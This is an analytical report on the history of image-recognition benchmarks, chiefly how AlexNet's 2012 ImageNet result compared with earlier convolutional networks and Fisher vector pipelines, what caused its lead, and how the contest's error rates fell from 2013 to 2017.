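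The lowest error rate fell by about 11% a year from 1998 to 2003, 2% a year from 2003 to 2010, and 19% a year from 2010 to 2012. In March 2011 the Lugano group wrote in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) that no one else had made a substantial improvement in seven years. On a log error scale, the 2012 record came about 20 years ahead of the 2003–2010 trend, but only about 5 years ahead of the 1998–2010 trend.

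Progress on MNIST sped up around 2010, two years before AlexNet. The evidence is thin, however, because the drop from 0.35% to 0.23% represents only twelve fewer misclassified digits. There was also little room left for improvement. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) put human error at about 0.2% and noted that some of the remaining mistakes involved broken strokes or wrong labels.

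The 2012 record also depended on averaging the outputs of 35 networks, most of them trained on digits stretched or squeezed to different widths. Because the networks made different mistakes, the average was more accurate than the individual networks, which had a mean error of 0.44%, slightly worse than the single network of 2003. Each network took almost 14 hours to train, or about 20 days in total on one GPU. Faster hardware had made the method practical, since training would have been very slow on ordinary processors.

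### Toys, small photographs and road signs

NORB, a benchmark from 2004, contains pictures of 50 toys in five categories: animals, people, planes, trucks and cars. Each toy appears from many angles and under six kinds of lighting. In *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) measured error rates of about 13% for support vector machines and 7% for convolutional networks on plain backgrounds. On cluttered images, the convolutional networks had an error rate of 14%, and support vector machines were impractical.

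Convolutional networks thus led on NORB from the beginning. But the competing methods used raw pixels or a statistical summary of them rather than descriptors such as SIFT or HOG, so the comparison does not show that networks had overtaken the best feature pipelines. Later networks lowered the error rate on plain backgrounds to 2.53% by January 2011. On the cluttered version, they reached 2.70% in February 2012, compared with 5.00% for the best earlier method.

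CIFAR-10 was closer to ordinary object recognition. It has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds, cats and planes, but each is only 32 by 32 pixels. In 2010 the best program, by Adam Coates and colleagues, had an error rate of 20.4%. It worked much like a bag of visual words, except that it clustered the pixels of image patches instead of hand-designed descriptors.

In January 2011 the Lugano group's convolutional network reached an error of 19.51%. Coates and Andrew Ng regained the lead later that year with 18.50%. In February 2012 a combination of eight convolutional networks reduced the error to 11.21%. Averaging explains only part of this gain, because single networks trained on the original images had a mean error of 15.9%.

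Convolutional networks had therefore overtaken feature pipelines on CIFAR-10 by February 2012, though this was still unclear in early 2011. The method closest to a conventional pipeline in Eckersley and Nasser's list is hierarchical kernel descriptors, which had 20% error in July 2011. The single network from January had an error rate only half a percentage point lower, but the combination of networks from 2012 made slightly more than half as many errors as hierarchical kernel descriptors.

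The German traffic sign contest of 2011 used real photographs of road signs in 43 classes, with 12,569 test images. Cireşan and colleagues reached an error rate of 0.54% by combining 25 convolutional networks. Human readers made twice as many errors, and the best competing program made three times as many, at 1.69%. No feature pipeline had done better than that, so convolutional networks were clearly ahead on this task. The task was narrow, because each image showed one sign and the researchers cropped it to a box that the organisers had drawn around the sign.

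The group's results of February 2012 show how widely the method worked. The table compares them with the best earlier result by other researchers.

| Benchmark | Classes | Best earlier error (%) | Combined networks (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 41% |
| NORB, cluttered | 6 | 5.00 | 2.70 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.50 | 11.21 | 39% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 1.69 | 0.54 | 68% |
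| Chinese characters | 3,755 | 10.01 | 6.5 | 35% |

AlexNet's error rate was 36% below that of the previous year's ImageNet winner. Four of the five reductions in the table are larger, and Cireşan and colleagues published them seven months earlier. The figures are not directly comparable, because the older records had stood for different lengths of time, but they show that a cut of more than a third was not unusual for a large convolutional network in 2012.

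The Chinese character dataset allows the clearest comparison between convolutional networks and feature pipelines. All earlier methods on that dataset extracted features and then reduced their dimensionality, whereas the networks worked on pixels. Training the networks took a few days on a GPU and would have taken more than a year on a CPU.

### The argument over who came first

Schmidhuber has argued that his group achieved deep learning's breakthrough in computer vision before AlexNet. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, count four computer vision contests that his team won with deep networks between 15 May 2011 and 20 September 2012. The ImageNet result followed on 30 September. These dates support Schmidhuber's claim that his group won contests first, but they don't show whether the earlier wins gave good reason to expect success on ImageNet.

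The usual reply is that success on small images with few classes did not show that the method would scale, since a method that could tell ten kinds of object apart might have failed on a thousand. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while the bicycle photograph in the previous section has 518,400, about 170 times as many. Dotan and Milli also stress the size of ImageNet, which in 2010 had 50 times as many classes as PASCAL VOC and 74 times as many images.

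This reply is only partly convincing, because the Chinese dataset had 3,755 classes and about 939,000 training images. By February 2012 there was good evidence that convolutional networks could handle thousands of similar classes and nearly a million examples. There was no such evidence for large photographs of ordinary scenes, because the characters were isolated, centred and only 40 pixels wide, and NORB's clutter was artificial.

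Earlier results on photographs of objects had been discouraging. LeCun (2008) reported in the lecture slides *Deep Learning* that a convolutional network trained only on labelled images classified 20% of Caltech-101 images correctly. The network had about 3,000 training images, 30 per category, compared with 60,000 in MNIST and 50,000 in CIFAR-10. The poor result may therefore reflect a shortage of labelled examples more than a difficulty with photographs. If so, a dataset as large as ImageNet would remove the main obstacle, though nobody could be sure of that before trying it.

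The early wins show that improvement on several small benchmarks had sped up by 2011 or early 2012 because of larger networks, GPUs and artificially varied training images, all of which also helped AlexNet. They do not show that error on ordinary photographs was already falling faster. Dotan and Milli note that nobody entered a deep learning system in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, so its results in those years could not reflect any progress in neural networks.

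### What researchers expected before September 2012

In a 2011 blog post, *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described labelling 400 of the images by hand and getting about 94% right. The best programs then scored about 80%. Karpathy thought it would be hard to go higher, partly because the training set seemed too small to include examples of everything in the test set, but he thought 85 to 90% might be possible.

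The Lugano group's networks reached 88.8% in February 2012, close to the top of this range. The group partly overcame the shortage of examples by shifting, scaling and rotating the training images. Random shifts alone cut the error of a single network from 28% to 20%. Eckersley and Nasser list a result of 90.5% from December 2012. In 2015, when the best programs were at 95%, Karpathy added a note that the prediction had been "way off". The forecast was too pessimistic about the following years, but it allowed for error to be halved, so the results of early 2012 did not contradict it.

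Doubts about neural networks were more general. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues described a trend in digit recognition towards ever more complex support vector machines. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton later wrote that convolutional networks had been "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer vision and machine-learning communities" until the 2012 contest (quoted in Dotan and Milli). All three had worked on neural networks for decades, and they wrote this after their approach had won. But in January 2011 Cireşan and colleagues wrote that deep layered networks were "by community consensus" among the most promising designs for recognising objects. That category included more than convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, and the group had its own reasons to describe the field as receptive.

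Some researchers also doubted the value of large datasets. Jia Deng, who led the 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet, recalled people asking why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when programs could not recognise even one well. If a network needed a million labelled photographs to show its advantage, researchers who saw little value in collecting them were unlikely to discover that advantage soon.

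Even supporters of neural networks disagreed about what was needed. After reporting the poor Caltech-101 result in 2008, LeCun called for methods that learn features from unlabelled images. The Lugano group held that ordinary backpropagation was enough, given fast hardware and enough labelled data. In 2010 it predicted that its approach held "great promise" for many visual problems. In January 2011 Cireşan and colleagues wrote that their convolutional networks seemed to be the best image recognisers that learn from examples, "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size". They gave no figure for a sufficient size and made no forecast for the ImageNet contest.

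## The ImageNet contests of 2010 to 2012 and the causes of the drop in error

By early 2012 convolutional networks held the records for recognising digits, toys and road signs, but nobody had shown that they worked on a million ordinary photographs. In the ImageNet contest that autumn, a convolutional network called AlexNet had a top-5 error of 16.4%, which was 9.4 percentage points lower than the previous winner's and 9.8 points lower than that of the runner-up, a feature pipeline. Changes in the contest explain little of this difference. A large labelled dataset, fast graphics processors and better training techniques contributed to it, and feature pipelines that borrowed from deep networks later closed about half of the gap.

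### How the organisers built the dataset

The contest used part of ImageNet, a collection of photographs meant to illustrate most English nouns. Its categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. By August 2014, ImageNet had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

Russakovsky and colleagues report that the makers found the pictures by searching the web. For the category "whippet", they searched for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed a whippet. The number of votes depended on the category. It might take five workers to agree that a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer could settle whether it showed a cat at all.

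The contest organisers chose 1,000 categories, none of which contained another, so "dog" and "whippet" could not both be on the list. Teams received 1.23 to 1.28 million labelled training images, depending on the year, and 50,000 validation images for checking their programs before submitting results.

### The entries from 2010 to 2012

Twenty-one entries competed in the three years. The table gives each team's best top-5 error with only the contest's own training images.

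| Place | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NEC and Illinois, 28.2% | Xerox, 25.8% | Toronto (AlexNet), 16.4% |
| 2 | Xerox, 33.6% | Amsterdam, 31.0% | Tokyo, 26.2% |
| 3 | Tokyo, 44.6% | Tokyo, 36.0% | Oxford, 27.0% |
| 4 | UC Irvine, 46.6% | National Institute of Informatics, 50.5% | Xerox and INRIA, 27.1% |
| 5 | MIT, 54.4% | – | Amsterdam, 29.6% |
| 6 | NTU Singapore, 58.3% | – | INRIA and Xerox, 34.5% |
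| 7–11 | Five teams, 60.7% to 78.7% | – | – |

The winning team in 2010 computed SIFT descriptors and local binary patterns, which record whether the pixels around a point are brighter or darker than the point itself. It encoded these features in two ways and trained support vector machines on the results. Xerox came second with Fisher vectors and won with them in 2011.

The main difficulty for Xerox was the length of the vectors in its 2011 system, which had about 524,000 numbers per image. At four bytes per number, the vectors for 1.2 million images would fill roughly 2.5 terabytes. The program therefore cut each vector into short pieces and stored only the index of each piece's closest match in a small catalogue. It then trained one linear classifier for each category.

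By 2012 most of the other teams had adopted Fisher vectors, including Tokyo, Oxford and Xerox, whose errors were within 0.9 percentage points of one another. Tokyo had cut its error from 44.6% to 26.2% in two years, but no feature pipeline in 2012 beat Xerox's 25.8% from 2011.

The winners in 2010 and 2011 also had large leads, of 5.4 and 5.2 points, or about a sixth of the runner-up's error. AlexNet's lead in 2012 was more than a third of the runner-up's error. It was also the only entry that did not use hand-designed image features.

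From 2011 the contest had a second task, in which a program also had to draw a box around the object. AlexNet won this task in 2012 with an error of 34.2%, which was 20% lower than the 42.5% of the 2011 winner, Amsterdam. The reduction in classification error was much larger, at 36%. The comparison between the two years is weak, because only two teams entered the 2011 trial of the task and Amsterdam did not enter it in 2012. The best feature pipeline of 2012, from Oxford, had an error of 50.0%, higher than Amsterdam's a year earlier.

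### Did the contest become easier or harder?

The categories changed between 2010 and 2012, although Russakovsky and colleagues treat the three years as comparable because the number of categories and the approximate number of training images stayed the same. For 2011 the organisers replaced 321 categories, partly to remove scenes such as "New Zealand beach", where it was unclear where to draw a bounding box. For 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog, which brought the number of breeds to 120. Only 639 categories appeared in every contest from 2010 to 2014, so more than a third of the 2012 categories were missing from at least one earlier year.

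The best check is to run the methods on the same images. The organisers published the correct labels for the 2010 test set after that year's contest, and other researchers kept using it. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced AlexNet, compared the network with earlier results on this set.

| Method | Top-5 error, 2010 test set | Top-5 error, contest images of its own year |
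|---|---|---|
| Six models averaged (2010 winner) | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Fisher vectors, two classifiers averaged (Xerox, 2011) | 25.7% | 25.8% |
| AlexNet, one network | 17.0% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, five networks averaged | – | 16.4% |

On the fixed test set, a single AlexNet made 34% fewer errors than the best feature pipeline. In the contest, averaging the predictions of five networks gave 36% fewer errors than the previous winner. The drop is therefore about the same size whether or not the categories changed.

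The Toronto team may have tuned its network to the 2010 data, which would weaken this comparison. The labels for that year were public, so the team ran most of its experiments on that version. But the 2012 test labels were secret, and AlexNet won by an even larger margin there, so tuning can't explain much of the result.

Two other published figures for AlexNet can cause confusion. The team's abstract compares an error of 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%, but the 15.3% came from a version that also learned from about 15 million ImageNet pictures outside the contest. The comparable figure, without those extra pictures, is 16.4%. The conference's online record of the paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues has a different abstract, which gives a top-5 error of 18.9% on the 2010 images. That abstract describes a network with fewer units and probably belongs to an earlier draft.

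The dog breeds could still have exaggerated AlexNet's lead over the runner-up, but they probably account for less than half of it. In ImageNet's comparison of the two entries, AlexNet was more accurate on nearly all categories, and some of its largest leads were on animals that are easy to confuse, such as weasels (52 points) and Great Danes (39 points). The 90 new breeds made up 9% of the test images. Even if AlexNet had led by 39 points on all of them, they would have contributed only about 3.5 points to its overall lead of 9.8, leaving more than 6 points from other categories.

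AlexNet's advantage also extended to objects that look nothing like animals. It was 36 points ahead on spatulas, which the Tokyo program recognised only 8% of the time. The Tokyo program's largest leads were about 6 points, on fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chain-link fences. All three have strong textures or repeated patterns, which may suit a method based on statistics of small patches.

### Had feature pipelines stopped improving?

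The runner-up's error rate of 26.2% in 2012 was slightly worse than the winner's 25.8% in 2011. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that feature pipelines had reached a limit just as AlexNet arrived.

The change of categories makes this doubtful. A single AlexNet had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 images and 18.2% on the 2012 images, so the 2012 set may have been about a percentage point harder. Xerox's error also rose, from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012, although it had changed its method and now had a partner. If the 2012 images were harder, Tokyo's 26.2% corresponds to about 25% on the older ones, a small improvement on Xerox's 25.7%.

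The correction is uncertain. The Toronto team used the 2010 data for its experiments, which could account for part of the difference between 17.0% and 18.2%. But the new dog breeds may have raised the error of feature pipelines more than AlexNet's, in which case a correction of one point is too small.

*Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives firmer evidence. It reported an error of 23.6% on the 2010 test set for its baseline, an ordinary Fisher vector pipeline. The best error for this type of system on those images was thus 28.2% in 2010, 25.7% in 2011 and 23.6% in 2013, none of them close to 17%. Feature pipelines were still improving after 2011, by about one percentage point a year, but more slowly than between the first two contests.

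### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet had the same general design as LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading digits, but about a thousand times as many adjustable numbers. Its input was a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. To make this image, the program shrank each photograph until the shorter side had 256 pixels, cut out the central square and took a slightly smaller crop from that.

Five convolutional layers came first:

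| Layer | Filters | Size of each filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 |
| 2 | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 |
| 3 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 |
| 4 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 |
| 5 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 |

The last number in each size is the filter's depth. First-layer filters covered the three colour channels, and later filters covered maps from the previous layer. Three fully connected layers followed, in which every unit received input from every unit in the previous layer. The first two had 4,096 units each, and the last had 1,000, one for each category. A final formula turned these 1,000 outputs into probabilities.

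Multiplying out the sizes in the table gives about 2.3 million weights for the convolutional layers, less than 4% of the total. But these layers required about 670 million of the roughly 720 million multiplications for each image, because the program applied each filter at many positions. The fully connected layers had nearly all the weights, so they were the most likely to memorise the training images.

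Training consisted of 90 passes through 1.2 million images and took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics processors, each with 3 gigabytes of memory. The network was too large for one processor's memory, so the team put half of the filters on each processor and let the two halves exchange results only at certain layers.

Each filter or unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum x through a simple function. Older networks often used tanh(x), which flattens near 1 for large inputs and near −1 for very negative ones. AlexNet used **rectified linear units**, which compute max(0, x), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero.

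The difference matters because backpropagation multiplies the correction signal by the slope of this function at every layer. At x = 3 the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so two such layers reduce the signal to a ten-thousandth, while the slope of max(0, x) is 1 for every positive input. A four-layer network with rectified units, tested on CIFAR-10, reached 25% error on its training images six times as fast as one with tanh. Krizhevsky and colleagues listed rectified units first among the design choices they considered most important, and wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without them.

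**Image augmentation.** AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, while its 1.2 million training labels carried only about 12 million bits of information (about 10 bits for each choice among 1,000 equally likely categories), so it could easily have memorised the training set. To prevent this, the program took a random 224 × 224 crop from each 256 × 256 image at every pass and often mirrored it. With 32 × 32 positions and two orientations, each image had 2,048 versions. The program also varied the colour and brightness of the lighting. The CPU prepared these altered images while the GPUs worked on the previous batch, so augmentation added almost no training time.

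Dropout switched off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half at each training step. A unit could not rely on particular other units, because they might be off at the next step. When the trained network classified a new image, all the units were active, and the program halved their outputs to compensate. For example, a unit with four inputs of 1 receives an average total of 2 during training, when each input is off half the time, and it also receives 2 when all four are on and halved. The effect resembles averaging many networks that share their weights. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

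### What the ablations credit to each part

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures the loss in performance. The next table lists the reductions in error that Krizhevsky and colleagues reported, in percentage points.

| Change | Gain in top-1 error | Gain in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many filters, on two processors | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
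| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Colour variation in training | over 1 | – |
| One of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | – |
| Averaging five networks (2012 images) | – | 1.8 |

Response normalisation reduces a filter's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly at the same position. Overlapping pooling takes the largest value from each 3-by-3 block, and the blocks are spaced two positions apart, so adjacent blocks share some values.

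Each of these gains is much smaller than the gap between AlexNet and the feature pipelines. The top-5 gains in the first four rows add up to 4.0 points. If these gains are independent, which the experiments do not establish, a single network without any of them would have had an error of about 21% on the 2010 images, still well below Xerox's 25.7%.

The paper does not report how much the most important techniques each reduced the error. Without random crops or without dropout, the network showed "substantial overfitting", meaning it did much better on the training images than on new ones. Without crops, the team would have had to use a much smaller network. The paper also has no result for a full-size network with tanh units. The ablations therefore measure refinements to a large network that already worked, and do not show how much of the drop came from the techniques that made it possible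 to train one.

That comparison may underestimate the gain from size, because the smaller network kept its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers at full size and so had nearly as many weights as the larger one.

Averaging also played a limited part. A single AlexNet network had an error of 18.2% on the 2012 images, already 8 points below the runner-up. Tokyo's entry and the 2010 winner also averaged several classifiers, so the practice was common and gave AlexNet no special advantage.

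### The role of data

All the teams in 2012 could use the same training images, and the teams of 2010 and 2011 had almost as many. The amount of data alone therefore cannot explain why AlexNet beat the others. It may, however, explain why a convolutional network could win on ImageNet when convolutional networks had done badly on earlier collections of photographs.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton addressed this question in a prologue and an epilogue they added to the 2017 reprint of their paper. They wrote that deep networks had disappointed people in the 1980s because the networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". They called the ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

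Results on Caltech-101 support the view that more labelled data helped reduce error. LeCun's 2008 network had no labelled pictures from outside Caltech-101 to learn from, and it got only 20% of the images right. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) used the same number of Caltech-101 images per category, but their networks had first learned from the 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, and they got about 88% right. These networks were also larger and used rectified units and dropout, so the extra data cannot explain all of the difference.

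More data brought smaller gains once a network had a million images. The Toronto team trained one network on the full ImageNet release of autumn 2011, which had about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then continued training it on the contest images. Its error was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for a network trained only on the contest images. The first network had twelve times as much data, but part of the 1.6-point difference may have come from its extra convolutional layer.

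AlexNet also outperformed earlier methods on a second, larger set of images. This was a 2009 version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories and 8.9 million images, half of them used for training. A version of AlexNet with six convolutional layers had a top-5 error of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best previously published result. This relative reduction of 33% is close to the 34% on the 2010 test set, although the task had ten times as many categories.

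Dotan and Milli think the importance of data is a reason to be cautious about the comparison. One method may do better with a few thousand examples and another with a million, so the choice of benchmark partly determines which method looks superior. They argue that ImageNet started a shift towards deep learning and, at the same time, towards evaluating methods with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions that suit deep learning best.

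Results on PASCAL VOC provide some support for this argument. Chatfield and colleagues trained a network similar to AlexNet on ImageNet and used its outputs as features for the VOC 2012 classification task. It scored 79.9%, and the best network they adapted to VOC scored 83.2%. The Singapore team that won the 2012 contest had scored 82.2% with hand-designed features and only the contest's own photographs. Although the Singapore program was much more elaborate, a team that had only VOC's small training set in 2012 had little reason to prefer a network like AlexNet.

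### The role of computing power

The contest data had been available since 2010, but nobody entered a deep network until 2012. One reason was that training on ordinary processors took too long for a team to compare designs. AlexNet needed about 11 processor-days on graphics chips. The Lugano group had measured a speed-up of 10 to 60 times from such chips for its own networks. If the same held for AlexNet, training it on one ordinary processor would have taken between about four months and two years.

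Feature pipelines needed much less computation to train. *Deep Fisher Kernels*, a later study of Fisher vector systems, reports that a leading system could learn thousands of categories from millions of images "within just a few hours". Computing power therefore did not limit the pipelines in the same way, and a faster computer alone would not have made one competitive with AlexNet.

AlexNet's total computation was not enormous either. Simonyan and colleagues trained their improved Fisher vector system for about a day on 200 processor cores, without graphics chips. A cluster of that size might have supplied enough computing power for AlexNet within days. But a cluster suits Fisher vectors better than neural networks. The 1,000 linear classifiers at the end of a Fisher vector pipeline are independent, so each processor can train its own share, whereas the parts of a neural network must constantly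 exchange results. Two graphics processors in one computer made this exchange practical for three researchers at a university.

The Toronto team also wrote that the size of their network was limited by the memory of the graphics processors and by how long they were willing to wait for it to train. They expected better results simply from "faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

Once trained, a network could take less processor time to use than a feature pipeline. Chatfield and colleagues needed about 2.4 seconds of processor time to compute features for an image with one of their networks and about 120 seconds with their best Fisher vectors, using several crops in both cases. Their Fisher vectors were unusually thorough, with patches every three pixels at seven sizes. *Fisher Vectors Meet Neural Networks* (Perronnin and Larlus, 2015) describes Fisher vector classifiers as generally needing less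 computation than convolutional networks, both to train and to run.

Researchers' attitudes toward neural networks probably also contributed to the delay. In the 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They had an interest in telling the story this way, but their account is consistent with the absence of neural networks from the first two ImageNet contests.

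### Could better feature pipelines have closed the gap?

AlexNet differed from its competitors in several ways at once. It had learned filters, many layers, augmented training images and a classifier trained together with the rest of the network. After 2012, researchers added some of these elements to feature pipelines, which makes it possible to estimate how much each of those matters.

Chatfield and colleagues tested augmentation on the VOC 2007 classification task. They took crops from the corners and centre of each photograph, mirrored them, and used all ten versions for both training and testing. Fisher vectors improved from 64.4% to 67.2% in mean average precision, and one of the group's convolutional networks improved from 77.0% to 79.9%. Both gained about 3 points, so augmentation cannot explain the gap of almost 13 points between them.

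The Fisher vectors with a larger visual vocabulary scored 68.0%. An earlier version from the same group, based on the 2010 method, had scored 61.7%, and the network most like AlexNet scored 77.4%. Careful work on the Fisher vectors had therefore closed 6.3 points of a 15.7-point gap, or about 40%.

This comparison favoured the networks because they had learned their filters from 1.2 million labelled ImageNet pictures, while the Fisher vector system learned from the 5,011 training images in VOC. The remaining 9 points could reflect a better method, more data or both. Colour explained little of the gap. Adding colour descriptors to the best augmented Fisher vectors made almost no difference, and a network given only greyscale images still scored 77.0%.

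Simonyan and colleagues ran a fairer test, because both methods learned from the same ImageNet training images. They tested the effect of adding a layer to a Fisher vector pipeline. An ordinary pipeline combines all the SIFT descriptors in an image into a single Fisher vector. Their "Fisher network" first computes a separate vector for each of many small, overlapping squares. It reduces each vector to the scores of 1,000 classifiers trained on the image labels. It then joins the results from neighbouring squares, shortens them again and uses them as the descriptors for a second Fisher vector that covers the whole image. The second vector can therefore represent larger and more complex patterns than a SIFT patch. The final classifier receives the vectors from both layers.

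The results below are top-5 errors on the 2010 ImageNet test set.

| System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Xerox's Fisher vectors, 2011 | 25.7% |
| Oxford's ordinary Fisher vectors | 23.6% |
| Fisher network, second layer only | 22.3% |
| Fisher network, both layers | 20.8% |
| AlexNet, one crop per test image | 18.3% |
| AlexNet, ten crops per test image | 17.0% |
| Copy of AlexNet combined with Fisher network | 14.4% |

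AlexNet had been 8.7 points ahead of the best published pipeline. The Fisher network reduced this lead to 3.8 points, closing 56% of the gap. About 2 points of the gain came from a better version of the ordinary pipeline and about 3 from the extra layer. The Fisher network used only one version of each test image, so AlexNet's 18.3% error may be the fairer comparison. On that basis, the Fisher network closed 66% of the gap, leaving 2.5 points. Some of that remainder might also have disappeared if the Fisher network had been trained with augmentation, as AlexNet was for both results.

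The extra layer shows that depth helped even when the lowest-level features were hand-designed. But the Fisher network was no longer a pure feature pipeline, because its middle layer learned from the image labels, as the layers of a neural network do, and part of its gain came from that training. It was still closer to a feature pipeline than to AlexNet. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the work, called it "predominantly hand-designed", with relatively few learned parameters compared with a convolutional network.

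Perronnin, who had introduced Fisher vectors to image recognition at Xerox, took this combination further with Larlus. They kept Fisher vectors as the first stage and replaced the usual linear classifier with several fully connected layers trained by backpropagation. This hybrid was significantly more accurate than standard Fisher vector systems and avoided the heavy computation of a convolutional network. The result suggests that some of AlexNet's advantage came from its upper layers, not only from its learned filters.

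The two approaches also made different mistakes, and hand-designed features still captured information that the networks of the time missed. When Simonyan and colleagues multiplied the probabilities from their copy of AlexNet by those from the Fisher network, the error fell from 16.8% to 14.4%. Chatfield and colleagues cite a network that scored 84.2% on VOC 2012 by itself and 90.3% when combined with the Singapore team's hand-designed method.

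All of these improved pipelines appeared after AlexNet, and their designers took ideas from it. They show that hand-designed features could achieve a much lower error than 26%, but they do not show that the field would have reached 21% by 2013 without the example of a deep network. The ordinary Fisher vectors at 23.6%, which closed about a quarter of the gap in two years, better represent the trend without AlexNet's influence.

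## ImageNet error rates from 2013 to the present

AlexNet's error in 2012 was 16.4%. Over the next five contests, the winning error fell to 2.25% in 2017, when the contest ended. The first three contests could not show whether 2012 was a one-time drop in error or the start of a faster decline, but the later results help to distinguish the two. On a log scale, they suggest a faster decline, because error fell by about as much in 2012 as in an average year afterwards. However, this conclusion relies on few data points, and it matters only if the scores reflect real progress in recognising images.

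### The winners from 2013 to 2017

*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) charts the winning error and the number of entries for all eight contests. The decimals in the table come from other published results. All the winners trained only on the contest's own images. The "halvings" column, calculated for this report, gives each winner's gain on the log error scale, so a value of 1 means the error halved.

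| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Halvings since the previous contest | Entries, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and Illinois | 28.2% | – | 35 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 0.13 | 15 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 0.65 | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 0.48 | 81 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 0.82 | 123 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 0.90 | 157 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.26 | 172 |
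| 2017 | WMW | 2.25% | 0.41 | 115 |

Entrants switched to convolutional networks almost at once. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used them in 2013 and nearly all teams did in 2014. Nine of the 18 teams in the 2013 classification task beat AlexNet's error rate, and 16 beat the lowest rate any feature pipeline had reached in the contest. The Oxford group's error fell from 27.0% with Fisher vectors in 2012 to 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014, when it came second with convolutional networks of up to 19 layers.

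The 2013 winner, Matthew Zeiler's company Clarifai, averaged the predictions of several large networks. Zeiler chose their designs with a technique that shows which image patterns a network's filters respond to.

GoogLeNet, Google's entry in 2014, applied filters of several sizes side by side in each layer. To keep the computation manageable, it first combined the incoming feature maps into a smaller number. For example, a layer that produces 64 maps from 256 with 5 × 5 filters needs 5 × 5 × 256 × 64 = 409,600 weights. If 1 × 1 filters first reduce the 256 maps to 32, the two steps together need 8,192 + 51,200 = 59,392 weights, about a seventh as many. The reduced computation allowed the network to be deeper and wider.

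ResNet, from Microsoft Research, solved a problem that made very deep networks less accurate. An ordinary network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20 layers, even on its own training images, so memorisation of those images was not the cause. ResNet added a shortcut around every few layers. If a group of layers computes F(x) from its input x, the network passes on x + F(x). A group that cannot improve on x can output zero and leave x unchanged. The shortcut also helps backpropagation, because the slope of x + F(x) is 1 plus the slope of F. If F has a slope of 0.01, the correction signal is multiplied by 1.01 instead of 0.01. Microsoft's networks had up to 152 layers.

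The 2016 contest was less innovative. Trimps-Soushen, a team from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, won by combining several networks of known types. The next two teams had error rates of 3.03% and 3.04% in ImageNet's official results. With 100,000 test images, chance can shift a score near 3% by about 0.1 percentage points, so the order of the top three means little.

The 2017 winner, WMW, was a team from the company Momenta and the University of Oxford. Its networks averaged each feature map over all positions and used the averages to set the maps' weights for each image. For example, a network might give more weight to maps that detect fur when much of the image looks like an animal.

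### One step or a faster rate?

The winning error rate halved 2.87 times from 2012 to 2017, or 0.57 times a year. The drop in 2012 was 0.65 halvings, which would have taken about 1.1 years at this later rate and about five years at the rate of 2010 to 2011.

Error fell too far after 2012 for a one-time drop to explain it. If error had kept falling at the old rate of 0.13 halvings a year, the 2017 winner would have had an error of about 15%. If AlexNet had brought a one-time drop and the old rate had then resumed, the winner's error would have been about 10.5%. Its actual error was less than a quarter of the lower figure.

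The result depends on the scale, however:

| Scale | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Gain per year, 2012–2017 | Gain of 2012, in years at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Log-odds | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1.3 |
| Log error (halvings) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| Reciprocal error | 0.33 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 0.3 |

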